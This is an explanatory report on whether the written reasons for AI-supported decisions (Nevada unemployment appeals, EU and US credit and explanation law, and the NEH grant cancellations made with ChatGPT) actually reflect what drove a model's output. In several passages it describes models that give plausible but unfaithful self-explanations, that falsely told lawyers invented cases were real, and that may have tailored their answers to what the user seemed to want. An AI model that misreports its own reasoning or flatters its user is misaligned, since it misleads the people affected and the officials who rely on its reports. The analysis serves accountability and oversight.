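# Explanations of AI-supported regulatory decisions: do they show what drove the model's output?

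## What is an AI-supported regulatory decision, and what can count as explaining it?

A regulatory decision is AI-supported when a public authority, or a firm acting under a regulator's rules, relies on an AI model's output to make it. Such decisions can include refusing a benefit or approving a drug. Somebody usually has to explain the result to the person affected, a court or a regulator. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made that explanation very easy to write. However, the written reasons may have little to do with what produced the result.

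In Nevada, for example, when a worker appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee acting as referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the state's unemployment agency was preparing in March 2026 to add a Google-run tool to this process. The tool compares the transcript of the Zoom hearing with earlier cases and with state and federal law, as Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) described. It then produces a ruling for the referee to sign. Officials said the tool could do this in five minutes, while a person takes between ten minutes and several hours. In trials on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents, but the agency's director says these faults are now fixed. The contract requires nine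 in ten of the tool's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers.

When a claimant loses, the agency could send her the system's documentation, including the nine-in-ten figure, or the transcript with the passages that weighed most heavily highlighted. It could tell her that a doctor's letter would have reversed the ruling. Or it could send a paragraph written by the model, saying that she left her job without good cause and that the law bars benefits in that case. She would probably find the model's paragraph the most satisfying, but of the four explanations it has the weakest guaranteed connection to how the tool reached the ruling.

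### Who explains, and to whom

A Nevada agency uses a model to decide claims. The state is responsible for each ruling, and the claimant can contest it. The agency's director has pointed out that these rulings could end up in court. But Google runs the tool, so it has better access to the model than the agency that must explain the ruling.

The situation is different when a company submits model output to a regulator as evidence. For example, a drug company might use a model to predict which patients will suffer a dangerous side effect, and include the predictions in its application. Nobody receives a refusal letter in this case, and the regulator wants to know whether the predictions are good enough for their purpose in the application. If they are not, the harm falls on patients, who will never see an explanation. The company holds the model and the data, and it has a commercial interest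 in what the regulator concludes.

A firm may also use a model to decide about a person, as when a bank scores a loan applicant, refuses the loan and has to give reasons. The regulator writes the rules and may inspect the bank later, but takes no part in the individual case. The applicant sees only the letter giving the reasons. Legal requirements for that letter differ between regimes, but in all of them the applicant has little way to check whether it is true.

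### Four kinds of explanation

Some models, such as small decision trees, need no separate explanation because a person can follow them from input to output. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "explainability" for the secondary methods that people apply when a model is too complex to follow this way. People use these methods to look for drivers, which are inputs or settings whose change would change the output.

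Documentation of the whole model is the oldest kind of explanation and the easiest to produce. It covers where the training data came from, how accurate the model was in tests and who is responsible for it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* distinguishes such process-based explanations, which show that a team built and ran a system properly, from outcome-based ones, which clarify a particular result. Regulators and auditors need the process-based kind because they have to judge the system before it is used on any individual case. It is nearly useless to the Nevada claimant, because every claimant would get the same document and she can't tell from a 90% success rate whether her case is among the other 10%.

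Feature attribution divides the credit for a single output among the model's features, which are the measurable properties it receives as input, such as age or income. In an invented example, a lender's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 0.72, against an average of 0.40, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.50. An attribution might assign +0.25 to two missed payments, +0.12 to a short time in the current job and −0.05 to income, which add up to the 0.32 gap between the applicant's risk and the average. SHAP, a widely used method built on the Shapley value from game theory, works this way. LIME, another widely used method, fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around the case in question. Engineers looking for a fault want these numbers, and so do a regulator's technical reviewers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points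 out that the calculations take a lot of computing power for the largest language models.

A counterfactual is the same case with one or more facts changed. Rerunning the lender's model without the missed payments might give a risk of 0.44, which means a loan. The rerun is necessary because features interact, so subtracting the missed payments' contribution of 0.25 from the original 0.72 doesn't give the same figure. The applicant needs this explanation most, since it tells her what would have to be different for her to get the loan. An investigator of discrimination needs it too. The Alan Turing Institute suggests using counterfactuals to show whether a similar person of another ethnicity or gender would have received the same decision. The method is harder to apply to a hearing transcript, because one fact may appear in a dozen places and all of them have to change together.

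A generated explanation is a reason that a language model writes in ordinary language. It may explain another system's decision, as when a bank has a language model turn the attribution numbers above into a letter. Herrewijnen and colleagues see value in this for readers without technical training, but warn that the wording can omit causal claims or invent ones that the numbers do not support. When the model explains its own output, the result is a self-explanation.

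Readers cannot tell which kind of explanation they have from its form. If a language model is asked to list the words that mattered most to its answer, the list will look just like a feature attribution, even though no attribution method has run. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested such lists by checking whether the model could still make the same prediction without the listed words, which it should not be able to do if those words mattered. Whether the explanations passed depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation.

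### How a language model writes a reason

A language model works on tokens, which are common words, fragments of words or symbols. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains the process to policymakers. Software splits the input into tokens and converts each one into a list of numbers. The model processes all of these together and, given the tokens t₁ to tₙ, returns a probability for every token that could come next, P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ). The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

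Suppose a draft ruling so far reads "The claimant left her job". The model might give "voluntarily" a probability of 0.5 and "because" 0.2, and spread the rest over many thousands of other tokens. If the model samples "voluntarily", every later token also depends on that word. Another run on the same transcript could select a different word. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a setting called temperature controls how much runs vary, and that at low temperature the model selects the most likely token nearly every time.

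The probabilities are computed from the model's parameters, internal numbers that training adjusts in small steps when the model's predictions are wrong. Kimi (2026), the model brand of the Chinese company Moonshot, reports that its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. (Parameters are part of the model, so they are not drivers, which belong to the case or its set-up.) Nobody wrote a rule about unemployment benefit into these numbers, so there is no rule to look up afterwards. Older systems did have such rules, and MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, came with an explanation component. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a rule-based program can display the rule it executed, while a language model computes in a highly nonlinear way.

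When the referee asks the tool why it recommended refusal, the tool generates a second output. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) describes producing such an explanation as "simply another execution of the language model". The input now consists of the transcript, the recommendation and the question, and the model continues that text with likely tokens, as before. Nothing in this procedure retrieves a record of the first computation. In Sarkar's view, asking for the recommendation and the reason in a single prompt does not change this, although the request may affect the recommendation. Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief full of invented cases. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and that Westlaw and LexisNexis had them.

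Sarkar goes further and calls it theoretically impossible for E to reflect the mechanism, provided that information about the first computation is not available when the model writes E. The argument depends on that condition, which may not hold. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the computation of each new token draws on the internal states of earlier tokens, including those in the ruling, so some information about the first computation could be available. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to describe their own internals did so more accurately than other models trained to describe those same internals.

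The evidence is thinner for models without such training. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models had seemed to report on their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions another test, in which models predicted their own temperature setting no better than they predicted other models' settings. It is probably too strong to say that ordinary models cannot explain their own outputs correctly. A self-explanation may happen to be right, but the way an ordinary model writes it provides no assurance of that.

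Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so these steps can shape the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answered "sugar cube" and then argued that a sugar cube, though white, looks dark once it is in the coffee. Because this justification came after the answer, it could not have influenced it. A model with a trace considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked them against the clues and chose the coffee bean. Even a trace written before the answer may omit things that influenced it, and researchers have tested for such omissions directly.

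Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that merely asking a model to explain its predictions can change how accurate they are. An agency that tests a tool with explanations turned off and then turns them on is therefore, strictly speaking, using a set-up it has not tested.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either one without the other.

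Here is an invented example. A benefit office's model recommends refusing a claim. Testers rewrite the employer's statement so that it agrees with the claimant's, run the model twenty times to allow for chance, and get a refusal every time. Then they restore the statement and cut greetings and repeated questions from the transcript, leaving every fact in place. Now the model recommends approval in nineteen runs out of twenty. The length of the transcript is a driver, and the conflict between the two statements, on this evidence, is not. Consider two explanations of the refusal:

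- "The claimant's account of why she left conflicts with her employer's."
- "The transcript was too long."

Most readers would accept the first explanation because it is plausible, but it is unfaithful. The second is faithful, and its absurdity is useful because it exposes a defect that the office can repair. A faithful explanation need not give a good reason for the decision. In this case, it lets people discover that the refusal is indefensible.

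Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it can have legal consequences. We should also expect such explanations by default. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) attribute the emphasis on plausibility over faithfulness to how developers train language models, which does reward text that people find coherent and helpful. Plausibility also depends on the reader. For example, a doctor may spot a flaw in a diagnosis that a patient finds convincing.

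Real cases are usually less clear than the invented one because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Researchers instead measure faithfulness through proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Herrewijnen and colleagues are more sceptical. They observe that removing a comma can change a language model's output, so a tester who edits a fact may be measuring the effect of changing the text rather than the effect of the fact.

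Officials, like models, may offer a post hoc rationalisation, a justification made up after a decision that was not its real ground. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes classic psychology experiments in which people confidently gave reasons that were demonstrably not the causes of their choices. But an office can test a model's explanation by running the model twenty times on an altered file, which it cannot do with a referee who remembers the case.

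Even a faithful explanation can be useless. A complete table of the model's internal activity would be faithful, but the claimant could do nothing with it. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore add a further property, actionability, which is whether an explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and take effective action. They treat it as dependent on faithfulness, since nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. If the claimant believes the sentence about conflicting statements, she will spend her appeal finding a witness against her employer, which will make the next transcript longer.

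The same paper also recommends treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model reached its output. This conflicts a little with the demand for faithfulness, but how much faithfulness matters depends on whether the referee or the model is really deciding. A referee who treats the model's paragraph as a draft argument, checks the statute and the transcript, and reaches a conclusion independently can use the paragraph even if it doesn't show what drove the model's output, because the reasons for the ruling are now the referee's own. If the referee only skims the paragraph before signing, the ruling adopts the model's output, and the paragraph's faithfulness matters a great deal. Nevada's agency expects the review to add 10 to 30 minutes per case. Junggab Son, a computer scientist who reviewed the contract and security documents, told The Nevada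 Independent that reviewers could trust the tool's decision too much.

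## What does the law require an explanation to show?

Whether an official makes the decision or only signs it also matters in European law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) reserves its strongest explanation rights for decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Those rights may not apply if an official really makes the decision.

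Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions unless a contract requires the decision, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person put their case to a human being and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article contains the word "explanation", which appears only in recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble.

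Academics argued for years about whether the GDPR created a right to explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that Goodman and Flaxman thought it did, while Wachter and colleagues thought it did not. Selbst and Powles replied that the GDPR's rights, taken together, required explanation in practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled the question in February 2025 in a dispute about a phone contract.

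### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the court papers, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK about the logic of the assessment, the company went to court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. By then it had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it told her nothing more after losing. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had told her enough.

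CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet had given her showed she had very good credit, but in the assessment it had sent to the phone operator, the company treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Vienna court worried that the right of access would be useless if companies could hand out incorrect information like this. It asked the CJEU what CK was entitled to.

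The CJEU required an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using CK's data to reach the result. The word "actually" matters most for faithfulness, because a company that describes a sensible procedure it did not use has not complied, however convincing the description is. The CJEU said that if the Vienna court confirmed the mismatch, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how the real assessment reached its result and why that differed from what it had told CK.

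The CJEU based this on the explanation's purpose, which is to let a person use her right to contest an automated decision. She can't use that right properly if she doesn't understand the reasons that led to the decision. If the reason she is given is made up, she will contest the wrong thing. This would happen to the benefit claimant who was told that her account conflicted with her employer's, when the length of the transcript actually drove the model's output.

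An explanation can also be completely faithful and still not meet the legal requirement. The CJEU held that neither "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. This makes the requirement difficult for anyone using a large language model, which contains no rule about creditworthiness to summarise. The company still has to find out what its system did with the applicant's data and explain it in plain words.

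For profiling like CK's, the CJEU suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have changed the result. This kind of counterfactual suits complex models well because the company can produce it by rerunning the case with the changed data, without understanding the model's internals. In the invented lending example, the lender could tell the applicant that it would have granted the loan without the two missed payments. Anyone with access to the model could check this.

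But a company can choose among true counterfactuals. Suppose the same applicant would also have got the loan if she had lived in a different postcode. The lender could mention the missed payments and leave out the postcode without saying anything false. The CJEU did not say how many counterfactuals are enough, and it left the national court to decide whether this form of explanation would be adequate in CK's case.

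The English text is also slightly unclear about how much a person must learn. One paragraph says that she must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand "how they have been used". A list of data would satisfy the paragraph but probably not the press release. The press release isn't binding, but it fits better with the rest of the judgment, since a list of inputs would hardly describe a procedure.

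### Who can check?

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the decision was based on what the company told her. Its expert thought she needed the mathematical formula, the value the company assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that were assigned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores produced by the same calculation in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's explanation against other results.

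She can use a different part of Article 15 to check that her personal data are correct, but the CJEU did not give her a general right to whatever she would need to verify the explanation. So the law requires a faithful explanation, but the person who receives it mostly has to trust the company that it is faithful.

In this case CK had reason to suspect the explanation, because it described a customer with good credit and CK had just been refused a €10 contract. A language model asked to explain the refusal would very probably have written reasons that fit a refusal, and CK would then have had no reason to be suspicious.

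A court or data protection authority may see more than the person affected. Under the judgment, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

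Data protection authorities can also demand all the information they need for their work, which could include the means to rerun a case. However, someone has to prompt them to look. A company that claims secrecy brings in the authority or court, but if it sends a fluent, false explanation without claiming secrecy, neither may ever examine it.

### When a score is itself the decision

CK could use these rights only because the law treated her assessment as an automated decision. Credit agencies used to have a good argument that they made no such decisions, because they only calculate scores and the bank decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made this argument to a woman called OQ after a lender refused her a loan. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

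The CJEU rejected this answer in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that where a bank "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the agency would have owed OQ no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank that had made it generally would not have known how the agency calculated the score.

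The judgment should make it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. If a European benefit office bought recommendations from an outside company and its officials followed them in 98% of cases, a claimant could argue that the recommendation was the real decision.

She might not win, though. The CJEU was worried about a gap between two organisations, which doesn't arise in quite the same way when an office runs its own model and its own official signs the ruling. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, because officials may agree with a good tool after checking it properly. The time they spend on each file and how often they catch planted errors would be better evidence of whether they are deciding.

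### The newer European rules

Two newer laws cover decisions in which a person plays a real part. The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives borrowers a right to an explanation, and the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, gives one to people affected by certain high-risk systems. Article 13 of the AI Act instead covers what the supplier of a system must tell the organisation that uses it.

| Provision | When it applies | Who must inform whom | Starting date |
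|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | The organisation controlling the data informs the person | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit check involves automated processing of personal data | The lender informs the consumer | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | A supplier provides a high-risk system | The supplier informs the organisation using it | 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III |
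| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a significant decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III | The organisation informs the person | 2 August 2026 on paper |

Under the directive, a consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the credit check, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask for a review. The right applies when the check "involves" automated processing, so a loan officer's signature does not remove it. (It would probably not have helped CK, since an ordinary phone subscription isn't a loan.)

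The directive does not repeat the CJEU's phrase "actually applied". But an invented account of the credit check would hardly explain it, and a court would probably read the directive in line with the GDPR judgment. EU countries must write the directive into their own laws, so the exact wording that applies to lenders will vary.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires suppliers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a duty to provide explanations that can be used to contest decisions, but the article gives nothing directly to the person affected. One misleading self-explanation would therefore not automatically breach it. A breach would be more likely if a supplier sold a tool whose explanations were regularly wrong and told users to rely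 on them, because those users could not interpret the output properly.

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (activeMind.legal, *Article 86*). It covers Annex III systems, including those used for credit scoring and public benefits, but not those used for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

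This right is wider than the GDPR's because it also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It may also be shallower. An office could tell a claimant that a model recommended refusal, that an official agreed, and that the main element of the decision was that she left work without good cause. This would be a fair account if the official had examined the evidence independently. But if the official had just accepted the model's recommendation, and the length of the transcript had driven that recommendation, the office would have described the AI system's role correctly and given a false main element.

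I expect a court would treat a false explanation as a breach of Article 86, because a false explanation isn't meaningful. But the article's wording doesn't settle this, and it is too new for the CJEU to have ruled on it.

Some technical work assumes the stricter reading. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) matches the Act's provisions to measurable properties of explanations and treats faithfulness as a baseline for all of these provisions, including Article 86. This is the paper's interpretation of the law, and it warns that a high score for a method does not guarantee compliance.

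### When does Article 86 start to matter?

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under EU product safety laws. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 is in Section 2, so the August 2026 date given for it in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* is now wrong.

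The right to an explanation in Article 86 still formally applies from 2 August 2026, the date the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave consumers. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the article in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that duties the amendments do not address keep their original dates.

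A claimant who invoked Article 86 today would probably fail. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the right will in practice apply only from December 2027.

She could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. But the amended Article 111 is a serious obstacle. Under it, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date, including every one in use today, only if their designs change significantly on or after that date.

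The same article could delay the right well beyond 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line. Private firms have no final deadline, and the European Parliament and Council say in the preamble that new copies of an old design are also exempt. A bank could therefore install an unchanged 2027 system in 2029 without coming under the new duties. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Suppliers of tools built on language models often replace the underlying model, and if each replacement counts, few of these tools will stay exempt for long.

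Meanwhile, the GDPR still applies to solely automated decisions, and the Consumer Credit Directive to loans. The people still waiting are mainly those whose benefits or job applications an official decides with a model's help.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit law is older and narrower, and it is more explicit about accuracy. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The official commentary on Regulation B says that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, so a lender may not give a plausible reason that played no part in the refusal.

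Some true statements also breach it. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards, because neither is a specific reason. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time. The European right to learn about the procedure goes further.

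Even an accurate list of reasons depends on a choice of method. The commentary allows a lender with a scoring system to compare the applicant with people who just passed, or with all applicants, and to report the factors on which she fell furthest below the average. Here is an invented example with a pass mark of 100:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
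|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 40 | 38 |
| Income | 25 | 35 | 45 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 28 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 103 | 103 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, she loses most on payment history (20 points) and time in her job (13). Compared with all applicants, she loses most on income (20) and payment history (18). A letter giving two reasons would therefore mention her time in her job under the first method and her income under the second. Both letters would be faithful to the scoring system, and a court could check either with simple subtraction. If a language model had written "insufficient savings", the same check would show that the reason was wrong, because savings are not a factor.

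Checking is harder when the lender's model has no such table of points. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that supervises consumer lending, said in Circular 2022-03 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that lenders using post hoc explanation methods must be able to validate the results, and that this may be impossible for some models. A circular interprets existing law and doesn't create new duties, so a lender would owe accurate reasons under Regulation B even if the Bureau withdrew this one.

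Regulation B excuses some inadvertent errors, such as clerical or electronic mistakes, if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent them. A lender that let a language model write its refusal letters might try this defence if a stated reason turned out to be false. The defence would be weak if nobody had checked the letters against the factors in the scoring model, since that check is the obvious precaution.

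These rules apply to lenders. US administrative law separately bars government agencies from relying on post hoc rationalisations when they explain their own decisions.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened it by replacing Article 22. The Act permits solely automated decisions more widely, while keeping tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had meaningful involvement in it, so having someone sign it without properly reviewing it should not be enough to avoid the rules.

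People still have rights to information about the decision, to human intervention and to contest the result. Cutter's *Explain Yourself* describes both the EU and UK versions of the GDPR as upholding a right to an explanation. British courts may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but they are not bound by it or its words "actually applied". An unfaithful explanation would probably still breach the UK rules, because false information would not satisfy the right to information about the decision.

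### Can anyone comply?

Some critics think these laws promise more than anyone can deliver. *An Uninterpretable Right* calls explanation rights reassuring but misleading, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning are too different for one to be expressed in terms of the other. On this view, a company that explains a model's output by giving reasons for it will inevitably misdescribe it.

This is a good objection to laws that require an explanation to give a model's reasons in the sense that a judge has reasons. It is a weaker objection to the CJEU's suggestion, because a counterfactual makes no claim about how the model works internally. For example, the statement that an applicant would have received the loan without two missed payments is true or false whatever happened inside the model. The objection is somewhat stronger for hearing transcripts, because counterfactuals are harder to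 produce for them.

An article in the National Law Review makes a more practical complaint, that firms can satisfy regulators with letters that reveal little. Its example is a letter attributing a refusal 40% to credit score, 30% to income ratio, 20% to employment history and 10% to other factors. Whether the complaint holds for such a letter depends on where the percentages come from. If the lender calculated them with a tested attribution method, they are evidence about the model, though they don't tell the applicant what to change. If a language model wrote them because refusal letters often contain percentages, they are false statements about the decision, and the lender has broken the law under both Regulation B and the CJEU's judgment.

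Properly calculated explanations can also disappoint the people who would have to use them in court. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to assess explanations produced by technical methods, with the GDPR in mind. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information. A lender could fix the first problem by having a language model rewrite the numbers as a friendly letter, but it would have to check the letter against the numbers before sending it.

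## What happened when agencies decided on generated reasons?

In the spring of 2025, two US officials used ChatGPT to look for grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds historical research, archives, museums and documentaries. Because they asked it for both an answer and a reason, they could not check the reason against a separate scoring model, as a lender can when a language model writes its refusal letters.

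The grant holders sued in a federal court in New York and won in May 2026. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon used the officials’ emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct what they had done.

### How ChatGPT came to write the reasons

Normally, outside experts review an NEH grant application, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens advises, and the chair decides. The agency almost never takes back a grant it has awarded. One official could recall only a couple of terminations in about twenty years, and in those he remembered, the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

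In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the grants made since January 2021 as high, medium or low for DEI and related subjects, or "N/A" if they saw no connection. In March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh came to the NEH from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the president's cost-cutting body. Both were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government or reviewed a humanities project.

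Fox wanted to cancel more grants than the staff had flagged, so he turned to the ones they had rated N/A. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a court filing from the grant holders' side, puts the number of N/A grants at 1,162. For each one, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer yes or no, then explain briefly, in under 120 characters total. Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

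A prompt like this is likely to produce weak reasons. Almost any project about people relates to diversity "at all" in some way, and the 120-character limit leaves room for only about twenty words. Unless the version Fox used wrote a reasoning trace first, ChatGPT also produced its answer before its explanation, as in the sugar-cube riddle.

ChatGPT said yes to restoring the oldest Dutch colonial house in Albany, because the work would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture. It said yes to an edition of Roman laws because the edition "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". A study of how the plastics industry influenced American building codes got a yes and a summary of the project, followed by the hashtag #DEI. (That answer ran to almost 180 characters and began with "This description", a phrase that, according to the American Council of Learned Societies, Fox had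 told ChatGPT not to use.)

Some of ChatGPT's answers may have depended on a single word. A whaling museum wanted an "inclusive" exhibit around a whale skeleton, and ChatGPT explained that an inclusive experience fit DEI principles. Fox could have tested whether the answer depended on that word by deleting it and asking again.

Instead he combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings in a spreadsheet that marked 1,057 grants as DEI. For some grants, the "DEI Rationale" column held ChatGPT's sentence word for word, and for the others it held a note that NEH had identified the connection.

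DOGE also went through the grants that nobody had marked. In the end it listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

These figures suggest that ChatGPT's answer often made no difference to the outcome. ChatGPT and the staff both left about 420 of the 1,477 listed grants unmarked for DEI. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE would not keep a grant related to DEI, so the 40 or so grants that survived must have been unmarked. DOGE therefore cancelled roughly nine in ten of the unmarked grants. A grant holder who proved that ChatGPT had misread her project would probably have lost the money anyway, because the previous administration had awarded it. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that the aim was to "start afresh".

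### What the acting chairman said under oath

The NEH chair has the legal power to award grants. Fox sent McDonald the spreadsheet without telling him that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons. A reader in McDonald's position would naturally assume that a person had assessed each project.

Lawyers later showed him some of the reasons and asked what he thought of them.

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for "yes" | McDonald's testimony |
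|---|---|---|
| Putting a medical library's flap books online | "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts" | The reason "mischaracterizes the grant" |
| Digitising African-American newspapers from California | "contributes to inclusivity by preserving and sharing underrepresented voices" | He did not think the grant involved DEI |
| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War | "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights" | He disagreed that the grant involved DEI |

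McDonald also testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

McDonald had noticed the problem before the cancellations, even without knowing where the reasons came from. On 1 April 2025 he wrote to Fox, recommending that funding continue where the stated rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component. The bad reasons gave a careful reader something specific to object to, which a bare list of yeses would not have done. But McDonald added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Without the power to act on his objection, he could not protect those projects.

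The grant holders never saw ChatGPT's sentences. They received a form letter that DOGE staff wrote and Fox sent under McDonald's name. It said that their grants no longer suited the agency's priorities, that NEH was redirecting its money to the president's agenda, and that each grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms. It did not mention DEI. McMahon found that nobody had determined that individual recipients were non-compliant. Like the misled benefit claimant, a scholar who believed the letter would have contested the wrong reason.

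### Did ChatGPT supply what the user seemed to want?

Judge McMahon wrote that it "would hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted grounds for calling grants DEI, and had produced them for that reason. She inferred this from how little reasoning many of the answers contained, and nobody in the case measured it.

The suspicion is reasonable, because developers train language models to write text that users find helpful. However, in his prompt Fox asked for a factual answer and did not mention cancelling anything. ChatGPT could detect the repetition only if it was part of the model's input. It was if Fox pasted hundreds of descriptions into one conversation, but it probably wasn't if he opened a new conversation each time.

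ChatGPT also answered no fairly often. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, neither the staff nor ChatGPT flagged about 400 grants. If all of these were among the 1,162 that Fox submitted, ChatGPT answered no to about a third of his submissions. The words "relate at all" and a term that Fox never defined could explain the many weakly supported yes answers, even if ChatGPT had no tendency to please him.

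A tester could easily distinguish between the two explanations by submitting the same descriptions again, once with a line saying the user hopes to keep the grants and once with a line saying the user hopes to cancel them. If many answers changed, the user's apparent wishes would be partly driving the model's output. Researchers have run similar experiments on other tasks to see whether models mention such hints in their explanations.

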